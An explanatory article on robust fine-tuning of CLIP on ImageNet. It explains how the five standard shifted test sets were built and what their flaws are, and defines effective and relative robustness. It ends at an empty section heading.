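# Robust fine-tuning of foundation models and the ImageNet distribution-shift benchmarks

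## Pretrained image models, fine-tuning and what "robust" means here

Robust fine-tuning means training a large pretrained model further on a particular task, using methods meant to keep it accurate on data that differs from the task's own. A pretrained model, often called a foundation model, is a neural network that its developers have trained once on a very large and varied collection of data so that other people can adapt it to many uses. Fine-tuning adapts the model through a shorter round of training on data for one of those uses. This usually makes the model better at the chosen task, but it can also damage abilities it already had.

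Most of the research concerns image classification, where a model has to name the object in a picture. Researchers typically take CLIP, a model that OpenAI published in 2021, and fine-tune it on photographs from the ImageNet dataset. They then test it separately on ImageNet photographs held out from training and on other pictures of the same kinds of object, such as sketches and paintings.

### ImageNet and top-1 accuracy

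ImageNet is a collection of labelled photographs arranged by the nouns in WordNet, a database of English that groups synonyms into single concepts. In August 2014 it held about 14 million images under 21,841 concepts. In this literature, "ImageNet" nearly always means a smaller, fixed subset used for classification in an annual competition that began in 2010. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes how the organisers built it. The version in use since 2012 has 1,000 classes, 1,281,167 training images, 50,000 validation images and 100,000 test images. The organisers did not release the test labels, and many researchers measured their models on the validation images instead. *Very Deep Convolutional Networks for Large-Scale Image Recognition* (2014) did so for most of its experiments. In work on robust fine-tuning, "ImageNet accuracy"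 still normally means accuracy on those 50,000 validation images.

How the images were gathered determines what an ImageNet picture tends to look like. For each class, the organisers sent the WordNet synonyms to several image search engines, in English and in translations that included Chinese, Spanish, Dutch and Italian. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, then viewed the candidate images beside a definition of the class and voted on whether each one contained the object. Harder classes needed more votes (a Burmese cat might take five, a cat far fewer). Russakovsky and colleagues checked 1,500 of the test images by hand and found five errors, so the labels are good. But the pictures are mostly photographs that a search engine returned for a noun, and a model can become very good at recognising these without becoming equally good at recognising pencil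 drawings.

Each image has one correct label, whatever else is in the frame. *Top-1 accuracy* is the percentage of test images for which the model's highest-scoring class matches that label. The competition mainly used top-5 accuracy, which counts an answer as correct if the right class is among the model's five highest-scoring classes. Research on robust fine-tuning reports top-1 accuracy, which is demanding because the model must pick the right class out of 1,000, including 120 breeds of dog. Random guessing would be right once in a thousand tries on average. Differences between accuracies are in percentage points, so a rise from 70% to 73% is a gain of 3 points.

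### CLIP and zero-shot classification

A network trained only on ImageNet can only choose among 1,000 classes, whereas CLIP has no fixed list of classes. To train CLIP, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, collected 400 million images from the internet with their accompanying text. They searched for text containing any of 500,000 words and phrases, mostly drawn from Wikipedia, and took at most 20,000 pairs for each so that common subjects would not dominate the dataset.

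CLIP consists of two networks, an image encoder that turns a picture into a vector (a list of numbers) and a text encoder that turns a piece of text into a vector of the same length. Each training step uses a batch of 32,768 image-text pairs. The training program computes the cosine similarity between every image vector and every text vector in the batch, which reaches 1 when two vectors point in the same direction. A batch of N pairs gives N² similarities, of which N are between an image and its real caption. Training adjusts both encoders to raise those N similarities and lower the other N² − N, a method called contrastive training.

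Radford and colleagues first trained a network to predict each caption word for word. It learned to recognise ImageNet classes three times more slowly than a simpler network that predicted only which words appeared. Training the simpler network to match whole texts to images instead made its learning about four times more efficient.

A model trained in this way can classify pictures with no further training. For ImageNet the procedure runs as follows:

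1. Turn each of the 1,000 class names into a caption, such as "a photo of a lemon".
2. Pass the captions through the text encoder, which gives 1,000 vectors.
3. Pass the picture through the image encoder, which gives one vector.
4. Predict the class whose caption vector has the highest cosine similarity to the image vector.

This is *zero-shot* classification, and a model that classifies this way is a zero-shot model. "Zero" means that the model is given no labelled examples from the target dataset. It may still have seen the same kinds of object in training, since 400 million captioned web images surely include many lemons. Radford and colleagues note that the term used to refer to unseen categories of object and that they use it more broadly, for unseen datasets.

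The wording of the captions makes some difference to accuracy. For example, ImageNet has separate classes for the construction crane and the bird, and the word "crane" alone could mean either. Putting class names into the template "a photo of a" raised ImageNet accuracy by 1.3 points over the names alone, and averaging the text vectors from 80 different templates added another 3.5. With these refinements, the best CLIP model reached 76.2% on ImageNet, matching the original ResNet-50, a standard image network trained on all 1.28 million labelled photographs.

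There is another way to describe the same procedure, and much of the later work depends on it. Suppose there are *k* classes and the vectors have length *d*. Set the *k* caption vectors side by side as the columns of a matrix *W* with *d* rows. If *g*(*x*) is the vector for image *x*, then the product

*f*(*x*) = *g*(*x*)ᵀ*W*

is a list of *k* numbers, each the similarity between the image and one caption. (The vectors all have length 1 in the geometric sense, so multiplying them gives the cosine directly.) An ordinary image classifier ends with the same operation: its last layer multiplies the features of the image by a matrix of weights with one column per class. The encoded class names are therefore a final layer. The difference is that the text encoder produced this layer from words, where an ordinary classifier would have learned it from labelled images. Once the matrix exists, classifying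 an image no longer needs the text encoder at all.

### Full fine-tuning and the linear probe

A CLIP classifier has two sets of adjustable numbers, the weights of the image encoder *g* and the matrix *W*. Fine-tuning on ImageNet runs the labelled training images through the classifier and changes some of those numbers to reduce the cross-entropy loss, a penalty that grows as the model assigns a lower probability to the correct class.

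*Full fine-tuning*, which some papers call end-to-end fine-tuning, updates both the encoder and the final layer. A *linear probe* keeps the pretrained encoder unchanged and trains a new final layer on its features. The probe takes much less compute but is less flexible, and Li, Noirot Ferrand and colleagues (2025), in *On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning*, observe that it is often less accurate than full fine-tuning.

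The choice between linear probing and full fine-tuning depends on the purpose. Radford and colleagues mostly used linear probes to evaluate CLIP because they wanted to measure the quality of its features, and full fine-tuning can hide weak features by changing them to fit each new dataset. Full fine-tuning may suit someone who only wants the best classifier for a given dataset, but the changed features may be of little use on other datasets.

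### Reference accuracy and shifted accuracy

The measurement that defines this subject comes from *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models* (Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues, 2021). The paper uses *reference distribution* to mean the kind of data a model is fine-tuned for. Here that is ImageNet, and accuracy on its held-out images is the reference accuracy. The paper compares this with accuracy on several *shifted test sets*, which contain all or some of the reference classes in images that were collected or drawn differently. The five usual ones are a repeat collection of the ImageNet test set, artistic renditions, sketches, objects in varied scenes, and photographs that a ResNet-50 had misclassified. All five are still in use. *Quantifying and Optimizing Simplicity via Polynomial Representations* (2026) fine-tunes CLIP on ImageNet and tests it on all of them, and *Sparse Autoencoders enable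 Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models* (2026) uses four.

Many papers, including both from 2026, call the ImageNet test images "in-distribution" (ID) and the rest "out-of-distribution" (OOD). These terms suit a network trained only on ImageNet, whose training and test images come from the same source, but they fit a zero-shot model badly. CLIP's pretraining did not use the ImageNet training set, so ImageNet is not "in" its training distribution in the usual sense, and sketches are hard to call "out" of a distribution made of captioned pictures from all over the web. Wortsman and colleagues avoid the two terms because their comparisons include zero-shot models. "Reference" and "shifted" are defined by the purpose of the fine-tuning, so they stay accurate whatever the model trained on earlier.

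Their main experiment used ViT-L/14@336px, the best of the original CLIP models. The name describes its image encoder, a large vision transformer that cuts a picture 336 pixels wide into patches 14 pixels wide. As a zero-shot model, it scored 76.6% on ImageNet and averaged 73.4% over the five shifted sets, weighted equally. Full fine-tuning on ImageNet raised its ImageNet score by 9.6 percentage points, to 86.2%, but lowered its average on the shifted sets by 4.8 points, to 68.6%.

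Three of the five shifted sets cover only 113 or 200 of the 1,000 classes, so the accuracy on ImageNet and the average over the shifted sets are not strictly on the same scale. The before-and-after changes are comparable because the test images stayed the same. These changes varied widely between the sets being averaged. With fine-tuning, accuracy rose by 6.3 points on the repeat collection of ImageNet but fell by 12.3 on the photographs that the ResNet-50 had misclassified. The losses were on images that differ from ImageNet in more obvious ways than who collected them.

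The zero-shot model had already done better on sketches and odd photographs, with the same encoder design and less training, so the difficulty of these images alone can't explain the fine-tuned model's lower accuracy on them. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) uses test sets whose labels people had checked carefully, and cites an experiment in which people were about as accurate on the repeat collection as on ImageNet itself. A classifier that recognised objects as reliably as people do should therefore lose little accuracy on the repeat collection.

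Fine-tuning does not always produce this conflict. Li and colleagues took a vision transformer pretrained on the larger version of ImageNet, fine-tuned it on pictures in one style from the DomainNet dataset, and tested it on the other styles. Accuracy on the unseen styles closely tracked accuracy on the style used for fine-tuning, and they found no trade-off between the two. Part of the difference is probably that zero-shot CLIP already has high accuracy on other styles, which fine-tuning can reduce. Li and colleagues' network had no text encoder to supply a final layer, so it could not classify the pictures before fine-tuning and had no such accuracy to lose.

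A fine-tuned model is robust if it gains reference accuracy while keeping or improving its accuracy on the shifted sets. Researchers often add a stricter comparison, *effective robustness*, which counts only the shifted accuracy beyond what the model's reference accuracy would predict.

### Natural, synthetic and adversarial shift

The five test sets are examples of *natural* distribution shift, which Taori and colleagues define as a shift that relies only on unmodified images. In a *synthetic* shift, someone alters existing images to test a model, for example by adding noise, blur, artificial fog or heavy compression, or by repainting a photograph in another style. By this definition, a pencil sketch of a dog is a natural shift and a photograph of a dog with computer-generated snow is a synthetic one. The distinction matters because the tester of a synthetic shift knows exactly how each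 pixel changed, whereas nobody can write down such a rule for the difference between two collections of photographs.

*Adversarial examples* are a special kind of synthetic shift in which an attacker searches for a change to the pixels that is too small for a person to notice but still makes the model answer wrongly. A common method, projected gradient descent, finds the direction of pixel change that would most increase the model's loss, takes a small step that way, trims the total change back to a permitted size, and repeats. The permitted size is often 4/255, meaning that no colour value on the usual scale from 0 to 255 may change by more than 4. ImageNet-A, one of the five natural test sets, has "adversarial" in its full name, but its photographs are unaltered and were selected because a network had misclassified them.

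The phrase "robust fine-tuning" is also used for resistance to such attacks. Ngnawé, Heuillet and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Fine-Tuning from Non-Robust Pretrained Models*, use it for fine-tuning on images that the training procedure has attacked. Chopra, Halbe and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Robustness*, fine-tuned a smaller CLIP model on ImageNet and found that a model can keep much of its accuracy under natural shift but lose all of it under attack. The weight-averaging method of Wortsman and colleagues gave 70.2% on ordinary ImageNet images, an average of 56.1% on three natural shifted sets, and 0% under attack. TeCoA, a method built to resist attacks, gave 52.5%, 37.2% and 24.4% respectively. *Finetune Like You Pretrain* (2026), which is about attacks, shares its main title with a 2023 paper on natural shift.

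## Five shifted test sets and how each was built

*Efficient and Versatile Robust Fine-Tuning of Zero-shot Models* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues) treats each of the five usual shifted test sets as an example of a different kind of change. Several teams built the sets in 2019 and 2020 for their own purposes, without planning them as a suite.

| Test set | Year | Images | ImageNet classes covered | How the pictures differ from ImageNet's |
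|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNetV2 | 2019 | 10,000 | 1,000 | New photographs, gathered by nearly the same procedure |
| ImageNet-R | 2020 | 30,000 | 200 | Paintings, toys, embroidery and other renditions |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 2019 | 50,000 | 1,000 | Black-and-white drawings |
| ObjectNet | 2019 | 18,574 (of 50,000) | 113 (of its 313) | Household objects in varied positions, places and views |
| ImageNet-A | 2019 | 7,500 | 200 | Photographs that a ResNet-50 misclassified |

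A low score on one of these sets may be due to the change in the images, to how people selected and labelled them, or to both. Each set has at least one known flaw in selection or labelling.

### ImageNetV2

By 2019 researchers had been tuning their networks against the same 50,000 ImageNet validation images for years. This can raise a network's accuracy on those images without making it better at recognising objects. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) tested whether this had happened by building a new test set with the original method.

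ImageNetV2 took its pictures from Flickr, a photo-sharing site also used for ImageNet, and included only those uploaded in a similar period, because objects such as cars and mobile phones have changed since. Mechanical Turk workers checked the candidates much as they had for ImageNet. They viewed grids of 48 pictures and selected the ones that showed a given object. At least ten workers judged each picture. A picture's *selection frequency* is the share of those workers who selected it, a rough measure of how clearly it shows the labeled object.

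Recht and colleagues also mixed original validation images into the grids to measure their selection frequencies. They then drew ten new images per class, matching the distribution of selection frequencies among the originals in that class. For example, if 40% of ImageNet's goldfish images had a selection frequency between 0.6 and 0.8, four of the ten new goldfish images would come from that range. Finally, they checked the set by hand and removed mislabeled images.

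Every model tested lost accuracy on the new pictures, usually between 11 and 14 percentage points. A ResNet-152, a deeper relative of the ResNet-50, fell from 78.3% to 67.0%. Chance can't explain the drop, since random variation with 10,000 images is about one point either way. Overfitting to the old test set is also an unlikely explanation, because the ranking of the models hardly changed, and the newest and most accurate models, which had the most opportunity to overfit, lost slightly less than the others.

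Recht and colleagues concluded that the new pictures were a little harder, and two other test sets they drew from the same pool of Flickr pictures supported this. Average accuracy was 3.2 points lower than on the original test set when they used only pictures that at least 70% of workers had selected, and 2.1 points higher when they used the ten most-selected pictures in each class. Average accuracies on the three new sets, all correctly labelled photographs from one source, therefore spanned about 14 points. In later work, "ImageNetV2" normally means the matched version, the hardest of the three.

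### The selection bias in ImageNetV2

The drop is surprising because the matching was supposed to make the new set as easy as the old one, and the workers' votes suggested that it had. The average selection frequency was 73% for the new pictures and 71% for the originals. *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) traces most of the drop to noise in those votes. Ten workers give only a rough estimate of how many people would select a picture, and matching on that estimate is inaccurate when the two pools of pictures differ in quality.

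As an example with invented numbers, suppose every picture is either clear, so that 90% of people would select it, or unclear, so that 60% would. ImageNet's makers have already removed most unclear pictures, so assume 800 of every 1,000 ImageNet pictures are clear. The Flickr pool has had no such filtering, so assume only 200 of every 1,000 Flickr pictures are clear. Suppose we then show each picture to ten workers and keep those that exactly eight select. A clear picture gets exactly eight votes about 19% of the time, and an unclear one about 12% of the time.

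| Out of 1,000 pictures | Clear, with eight votes | Unclear, with eight votes | True average selection frequency of those kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 155 | 24 | 86% |
| Flickr | 39 | 97 | 69% |

Although both groups have a measured selection frequency of exactly 80%, most of the ImageNet pictures are clear ones that scored slightly lower than usual, while most of the Flickr pictures are unclear ones that scored higher than usual by chance.

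Engstrom and colleagues also work this out for a simple mathematical model. Let *s* be a picture's true selection frequency, and let *s* follow a Beta(α + 1, β) distribution in ImageNet and a Beta(α, β) distribution in the Flickr pool. (Beta distributions are a standard family of curves for quantities between 0 and 1.) If *n* workers judge each picture, the matched set has the distribution

*n* / (*n* + α + β) · *p*(*s*) for ImageNet + (α + β) / (*n* + α + β) · *p*(*s*) for Flickr.

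With α = β = 2 and ten workers, the first weight is 10/14 and the second is 4/14, so in effect 29% of the matched set is unfiltered Flickr images. With 40 workers the share falls to 9%, and it stays above zero for any finite number of workers.

Collecting more votes on the same pictures should expose the problem, because pictures that scored high by luck should score lower the second time. Engstrom and colleagues collected 40 new votes per picture from workers they had screened. The average selection frequency was now 85.2% for the original ImageNet pictures and 80.7% for the ImageNetV2 pictures, whereas ImageNetV2 had been slightly ahead in the earlier votes. They also found signs of the bias in those earlier votes. When they repeated the matching with only five of the ten original votes per picture, which makes the estimates noisier, the accuracy drop grew from 12 points to 14.

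Finally, Engstrom and colleagues estimated how accurate models would be on ImageNetV2 if its true selection frequencies matched ImageNet's. Reweighting the pictures by the 40 new votes cut the average drop from 11.7 points to 5.7. Because 40 votes are still noisy, they also tried two ways of correcting for the remaining noise, which gave drops of 4.6 and 3.6 points. They prefer the 3.6 figure, with an uncertainty of 1.5 points either way. All three estimates are less than half the original drop. They could not tell how much of the remaining drop is overfitting and how much is some harmless difference between the collections.

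The correction raised the estimated accuracy of every classifier examined, so it has little bearing on a comparison of one model before and after fine-tuning. It matters more for interpreting the drop in accuracy, most of which seems to come from less clear pictures. The classifiers' sensitivity to such pictures is still a weakness, since people did about equally well on both sets in the experiment that Taori and colleagues cite.

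### ImageNet-R and scoring on part of the classes

ImageNet's original annotation instructions excluded paintings and drawings. In *The Many Faces of Robustness*, Hendrycks, Dorundo and colleagues (2020) collected these excluded kinds of images to build ImageNet-R, where "R" stands for renditions. They searched mainly on Flickr, adding words such as "cartoon", "origami", "tattoo" or "plush object" to the class name. Mechanical Turk workers picked out the true examples, and graduate students then removed pictures with wrong or multiple labels. The set tests whether a classifier can recognize objects without their usual texture. An embroidered lighthouse, for example, has roughly the shape of a lighthouse but none of its usual surface texture.

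ImageNet-R covers only 200 of ImageNet's classes, partly because renditions of some objects, such as radiators, are much harder to find than renditions of others, such as strawberries. Using all 1,000 classes would also have required annotators to distinguish cartoon Norwich terriers from cartoon Norfolk terriers. Because the 200 classes are fairly distinct, the labels are more reliable, and a model's wrong answer is a serious mistake.

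An ImageNet classifier produces 1,000 scores for each picture. When a test set contains only 200 of the classes, the usual method is to ignore the scores of the 800 absent classes and take the highest of the remaining 200. For a zero-shot model, this means keeping only the 200 corresponding columns of the matrix *W*. The task becomes much easier because many of the classes that the model might have confused with the right one are gone.

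ImageNet accuracy therefore has to be measured on the same classes. A ResNet-50 correctly classifies about 76% of ImageNet's validation images when it chooses among all 1,000 classes. Hendrycks and colleagues measured 92.1% on the validation images of the 200 ImageNet-R classes alone and 36.1% on ImageNet-R itself, a drop of 56 points. Subtracting 36.1 from 76 would understate the drop as 40 points.

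Comparing accuracy on a 200-class test set with accuracy on all 1,000 ImageNet classes can make a loss look like a gain. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *What Drives Test-Time Adaptation for CLIP?*, report that a smaller zero-shot CLIP model scores 66.7% on ImageNet and 74.0% on ImageNet-R. The model had five times as many classes to choose from on ImageNet, so these scores don't show that it recognises embroidery better than photographs. Huang and colleagues also average accuracy over four shifted sets, two of which have 200 classes, and subtract the result from the model's ImageNet accuracy, so their 9.5-point drop probably understates the effect of the shifts.

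A smaller drop in accuracy doesn't always mean a better model, even when the drop is measured on matching classes. Hendrycks and colleagues tested a ResNet-50 trained to resist adversarial attack. It scored 74.9% on the ordinary photographs and 31.4% on the renditions, both lower than the ordinary network's scores. Its drop was smaller, at 43.5 points against 56, because it had less accuracy to lose.

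ImageNet-R covers tattoos, toys, video games and much else, including line drawings from an older collection, ImageNet-Sketch. A single score on the whole set doesn't show which of these a model classifies poorly.

### ImageNet-Sketch and the shared drawings

Wang, Ge and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Robust Global Representations by Penalizing Local Predictive Power*, made ImageNet-Sketch to test their own training method. They believed that networks rely too much on small local patterns, such as a patch of fur, and too little on an object's overall shape. In one example, a network mistook an Afghan hound for a mop. The images in ImageNet-Sketch are black-and-white drawings with little texture, so a classifier has to use shape.

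Wang and colleagues collected the drawings by searching Google Images for "sketch of" followed by the class name, restricting the results to black and white, and taking 100 images per class. They then removed irrelevant pictures and pictures of similar but different classes by hand. The target was 50 images for each of the 1,000 classes, the same as in ImageNet's validation set, so scoring needs no adjustment. AlexNet, the 2012 network they used as a baseline, classified 12.0% of the drawings correctly. Recht and colleagues had measured its accuracy on ordinary ImageNet images at 56.5%, so the drop is about 44 points. Wang and colleagues' new training method raised the score on the drawings by only one point.

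When a class had fewer than 50 good drawings, Wang and colleagues added flipped and rotated copies to reach 50, so the set contains fewer than 50,000 separate drawings. A model that recognises one drawing will probably recognise its mirror image too, so a copy adds less information than a new drawing would. The copies also give some drawings more weight than others.

Hendrycks and colleagues found this and other faults when they reused ImageNet-Sketch's line drawings in ImageNet-R. They left out the mirrored duplicates, some all-black images, and the whole "pirate ship" class, whose pictures had been wrong from the start. These removals did not change ImageNet-Sketch itself.

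Because ImageNet-R borrows pictures from ImageNet-Sketch, the two sets are not independent. ImageNet-Sketch has 50 pictures for each of ImageNet-R's 200 classes, so at most 10,000 of the 30,000 pictures in ImageNet-R can come from it. A method's gains on the two sets are therefore partly measured on the same drawings.

### ObjectNet

ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch change the style of the picture. ObjectNet, which Barbu, Mayo and colleagues published in 2019, uses only photographs and changes how the object appears in them. Its makers commissioned new photographs instead of searching the web. *ObjectNet Dataset* (Borji, 2020) describes how Mechanical Turk workers photographed everyday objects with a mobile app, varying the background, rotation and viewpoint. ObjectNet was meant to stop networks from relying on patterns they can learn from ordinary photo collections, such as that a chair usually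 stands upright on a floor.

*Spoken ObjectNet* (2021) points out that the photographs were new, whereas other collections had used pictures already on the internet. This is an advantage in testing models trained on web data. The licence also forbids training on the set. However, workers could only photograph things that they had at hand and could move. Borji notes that the objects are indoor ones that are not very large, very small, fragile or dangerous.

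ObjectNet has 313 classes, of which 113 match ImageNet classes and have 55 to 284 photographs each. Tests of ImageNet classifiers use only these 113 classes, and any ImageNet accuracy used for comparison should cover the same ones. Barbu and colleagues reported that the best networks of the time scored 40 to 45 percentage points lower on ObjectNet than on ImageNet.

Borji thought that part of this drop had a simpler cause. ImageNet photographs often show one object close up, whereas many ObjectNet photographs show a cluttered room, and a classifier that names another object in the room is marked wrong. He drew a box around the labelled object in all 18,574 photographs and ran six networks on the contents of the boxes. Their accuracy was 20 to 30 points higher than in his own tests on the whole photographs. One network's accuracy on bananas rose from 27% to 70%.

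The improvement over the published results was smaller, about 10 to 15 points. Borji's figure of 20 to 30 points starts from a lower base because his own scores on whole photographs were lower than those of Barbu and colleagues, who had not released their code at the time. He estimated that a gap of at least 15 points between ImageNet and ObjectNet would remain even with the most generous allowance for the boxes, and he concluded that ObjectNet is still a hard and useful test.

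Borji also found wrong labels while going through the photographs one by one, and his examples include a "pillow", a "skirt" and a "tray". Some pet food containers could be identified only by reading the packaging. In many photographs the hand holding the object covered part of it, and others were too dark to make out a printer. Some classes overlap, such as bath towel, full-sized towel and bed sheet, or envelope and letter. Borji gives examples of these faults but doesn't report how often they occur, so their effect can't be subtracted from a model's error.

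People still seem to recognize the objects in the photographs. In a pilot study by Barbu and colleagues, they named the objects correctly about 95% of the time. The scoring was more lenient than a classifier's top-1 score, because a person could list several objects and top-1 allows only one answer. *Contemplating real-world object classification* (2021), a later version of Borji's critique, also reports top-5 accuracy, because ObjectNet has no labels for the other objects in view.

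It is also doubtful whether the boxes make the test fairer. They remove clutter, but also much of the unusual background that ObjectNet was built to include, and a classifier in ordinary use gets no box. Later work on fine-tuning generally tests on whole photographs.

### ImageNet-A

Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019), in *Natural Adversarial Examples*, suspected that ImageNet's test pictures are easy because the surroundings give the answer away, as a green pasture suggests a cow. They looked for photographs in which such clues fail. They first chose 200 classes, leaving out any that were very rare, had changed since 2012 (the iPod, for example) or overlapped with one another. They downloaded photographs from Flickr, the search engine DuckDuckGo, and iNaturalist, where users post and label pictures of wildlife. Two ResNet-50 networks then did most of the sorting:

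1. Each network looked at ten crops of the photograph. If either got any crop right, the photograph was out.
2. If either network gave the correct class a probability above 15%, the photograph was also out.
3. The team kept at most 15 photographs of any one confusion, so that the set would not fill up with Persian cats mistaken for lynxes.
4. From what remained, graduate students chose clear photographs that showed only one of the classes.

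For dragonflies, the team started with 81,413 photographs. The networks left 8,925, the limit on repeated confusions left 1,452, and the students chose 80.

A newly trained ResNet-50 classified 2.17% of ImageNet-A images correctly. Ordinary classifiers usually reach 90% or more on ImageNet's own images of the same 200 classes, so the drop is close to 90 points. Hendrycks and colleagues put human accuracy on ImageNet-A at about 90%.

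A photograph could enter the test set only if a ResNet-50 failed on it. The two networks that did the sorting would therefore score close to zero however good ResNet-50s are in general, and a new network of the same design could hardly do much better. The score also doesn't measure how often such a network fails in ordinary use, because the two networks rejected 89% of the dragonfly photographs as too easy and the students selected fewer than 1% of the rest.

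The filter also makes the relation between ImageNet accuracy and ImageNet-A accuracy nonlinear. AlexNet scores 56.5% on ImageNet and 1.8% on ImageNet-A, the ResNet-50 scores about 76% and 2.2%, and the ResNet-152 scores 78.3% and 6.1%. The first 20 points of extra ImageNet accuracy therefore bring less than half a point on ImageNet-A, and the next two bring about four. The ResNet-50 scores so low because the filter selected photographs it fails on, while weaker networks fail because the photographs are hard. A straight line through all the models fits such data badly, which is a problem for effective robustness because that measure depends on a fitted baseline.

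Hendrycks and colleagues reply that the photographs reveal weaknesses beyond those of one network. DenseNet-121, which has a different design and was not used in the filtering, also scored about 2%. A vision transformer, which works quite differently, did better but reached only 28.2%. They also trained a ResNet-50 on four fifths of ImageNet-A and tested it on the remaining fifth. It still scored below 2%, so the set does not seem to contain a simple regularity that a network could learn. Many of the mistakes made sense when they looked at the pictures, because networks associated hummingbird feeders with hummingbirds and snow with shovels.

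This is good evidence of shared weaknesses, but it doesn't remove the effect of the selection. A model whose mistakes differ from a ResNet-50's has an advantage on ImageNet-A, and CLIP probably has this advantage because it was trained differently. Fine-tuning on ImageNet may then cause CLIP to make some of the same mistakes as the ResNet-50. If so, accuracy would fall more on ImageNet-A than on the other sets, which may explain some of the 12.3 points that Wortsman and colleagues' model lost there.

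### ImageNet-C, video frames and the usual average

Researchers also use ImageNet-C, a test set with a synthetic shift. *Rethinking Natural Adversarial Examples for Classification Models* (2021) describes it as 15 types of corruption applied to ImageNet's validation images, so any loss of accuracy on it must come from a known alteration.

Accuracy on ImageNet-C is a poor substitute for accuracy on the five shifted test sets. The zero-shot CLIP model that Huang and colleagues tested averaged 57.2% on four natural sets but only 25.5% on the corrupted images. Training methods that help with corruption also help unevenly on the natural sets. AugMix, which trains a network on random mixtures of simple image transformations, raised a ResNet-50 from 36.1% to 41.1% on ImageNet-R, but only from 2.2% to 3.8% on ImageNet-A. Artificial and natural results agree more closely for blur. The ImageNet-R team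 collected 1,000 naturally blurry photographs and found that results on artificial blur were a fair guide to results on these.

ImageNet-Vid-Robust and YTBB-Robust also test consistency. They consist of groups of neighbouring video frames that look almost the same to a person, and a classifier gets full credit only if it is right on every frame in a group. The ImageNet-A paper gives an example of inconsistency in which a classifier labelled a swimming alligator a cliff, a lynx and a fox squirrel from one frame to the next.

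The five sets probably became the usual choice because they are convenient as well as varied. All five use ImageNet's classes, so anyone with an ImageNet classifier can evaluate it on them without further training. Each contains unmodified pictures and is scored by ordinary accuracy. Other natural test sets from the same years lack one or more of these features. The ImageNet-R paper also introduced a set of shop fronts from Google Street View and a set of clothing photographs, but both have their own classes and need their own training data, and the team could keep each copy of the shop-front images for only 30 days. Once Wortsman and colleagues had reported their main results on the five sets, later researchers had another reason to use them, because they wanted comparable results.

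Some papers leave out ObjectNet, including one by Huang and colleagues, who average only ImageNetV2, ImageNet-Sketch, ImageNet-A and ImageNet-R. This can raise the average. For one version of their own method, Kim and colleagues report 67.7% on ImageNetV2, 70.8% on ImageNet-R, 47.8% on ImageNet-Sketch, 49.7% on ObjectNet and 35.6% on ImageNet-A, which average 54.3% with ObjectNet and 55.5% without it. Leaving out ObjectNet also increases the weight of drawings and other renditions from two fifths of the average to half.

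## The 204-model study and the measure of effective robustness

Classifiers that do better on ImageNet usually do better on the shifted test sets too. A new training method may therefore raise a model's score on sketches just by making it a better classifier in general. Taori and colleagues proposed a way to separate this effect from robustness and applied it to 204 ImageNet models under up to 213 test conditions.

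The study illustrates the problem with two imaginary models. One scores 80% on the reference set and 75% on a shifted set, and the other scores 90% and 76%. The second model is ten points better on the reference set but only one point better on the shifted set. To judge whether that one-point gain is smaller than expected, we need to know what shifted accuracy is typical for a given reference accuracy.

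### The baseline line

Taori and colleagues estimated this from 78 *standard* models, ranging from AlexNet to the much newer EfficientNets. A model counts as standard if its makers trained it only on the 1,000-class ImageNet training set and took no special measures for robustness. These models lie close to a straight line, called the baseline, in a plot of shifted accuracy against reference accuracy.

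The line is straight only when the axes are stretched. Taori and colleagues convert each accuracy *x*, written as a fraction, to its logit, ln(*x* / (1 − *x*)), which is the logarithm of the odds of a correct answer. On this scale a rise from 90% to 95% is nearly twice as large as a rise from 50% to 60%. The baseline is

β(*x*) = expit(*w* · logit(*x*) + *b*),

where expit converts a logit back to an accuracy. Linear regression on the standard models gives *w* and *b*, with a separate fit for each shifted test set. If a shifted set covers only some ImageNet classes, *x* is the accuracy on those classes. The effective robustness of a model *f* is then

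ρ(*f*) = acc_shift(*f*) − β(acc_ref(*f*)).

It is measured in ordinary percentage points, and a model exactly on the line has a ρ of zero.

Effective robustness is only as reliable as the line fitted to the models' accuracies. The line's r², the share of the variation in shifted accuracy that it explains, was 1.00 after rounding for ImageNetV2 and 0.95 for ObjectNet. On ImageNet-A, the trend bends at the accuracy of a ResNet-50, so Taori and colleagues fitted a separate line on each side of the bend.

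For a worked example, take the invented line logit(β) = logit(*x*) − 0.6 and a pretrained model that scores 76% on the reference set and 70% on the shifted set. The logit of 0.76 is 1.15. Subtracting 0.6 leaves 0.55, which converts back to 63.5%. The model is therefore about 6.5 points above the line. Suppose that fine-tuning then raises both of its scores:

| | Reference accuracy | Shifted accuracy | Baseline prediction | ρ |
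|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 76.0% | 70.0% | 63.5% | +6.5 |
| After fine-tuning | 86.0% | 76.8% | 77.1% | −0.3 |

Fine-tuning raised shifted accuracy by 6.8 points, but effective robustness fell to zero. The fine-tuned model's shifted accuracy is no higher than we would expect of a standard model with 86% reference accuracy. Effective robustness (ρ) can therefore fall even when accuracy improves on both test sets.

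### Relative robustness

Taori and colleagues pair effective robustness with a simpler quantity, *relative robustness*, which is the change in shifted accuracy that an intervention causes. If *f*′ is the model with the intervention and *f* is the same model without it,

τ(*f*′) = acc_shift(*f*′) − acc_shift(*f*).

In the example, fine-tuning has a τ of +6.8 points.

Relative robustness increases with any general improvement in the classifier, and a method can increase effective robustness by making the model worse, so neither measure is enough alone. *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) describes an extreme case in which a classifier guesses a random class for some pictures. If a model on the invented line, with 86% reference accuracy and 77.1% shifted accuracy, guesses at random half the time, its scores fall to about 43% and 39%. The line predicts only about 29% shifted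 accuracy for a model with 43% reference accuracy, so the model's effective robustness is about +9 points, although its relative robustness is about −38 points.

Taori and colleagues found a similar pattern with a real training method. On the video frames of ImageNet-Vid-Robust, ResNet-50s trained to resist adversarial attacks averaged 4.3 points of effective robustness but −8.5 points of relative robustness, so the ordinary ResNet-50 was more accurate on these frames. Taori and colleagues therefore regard an intervention as useful only if both quantities are positive.

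### What the 204 models showed

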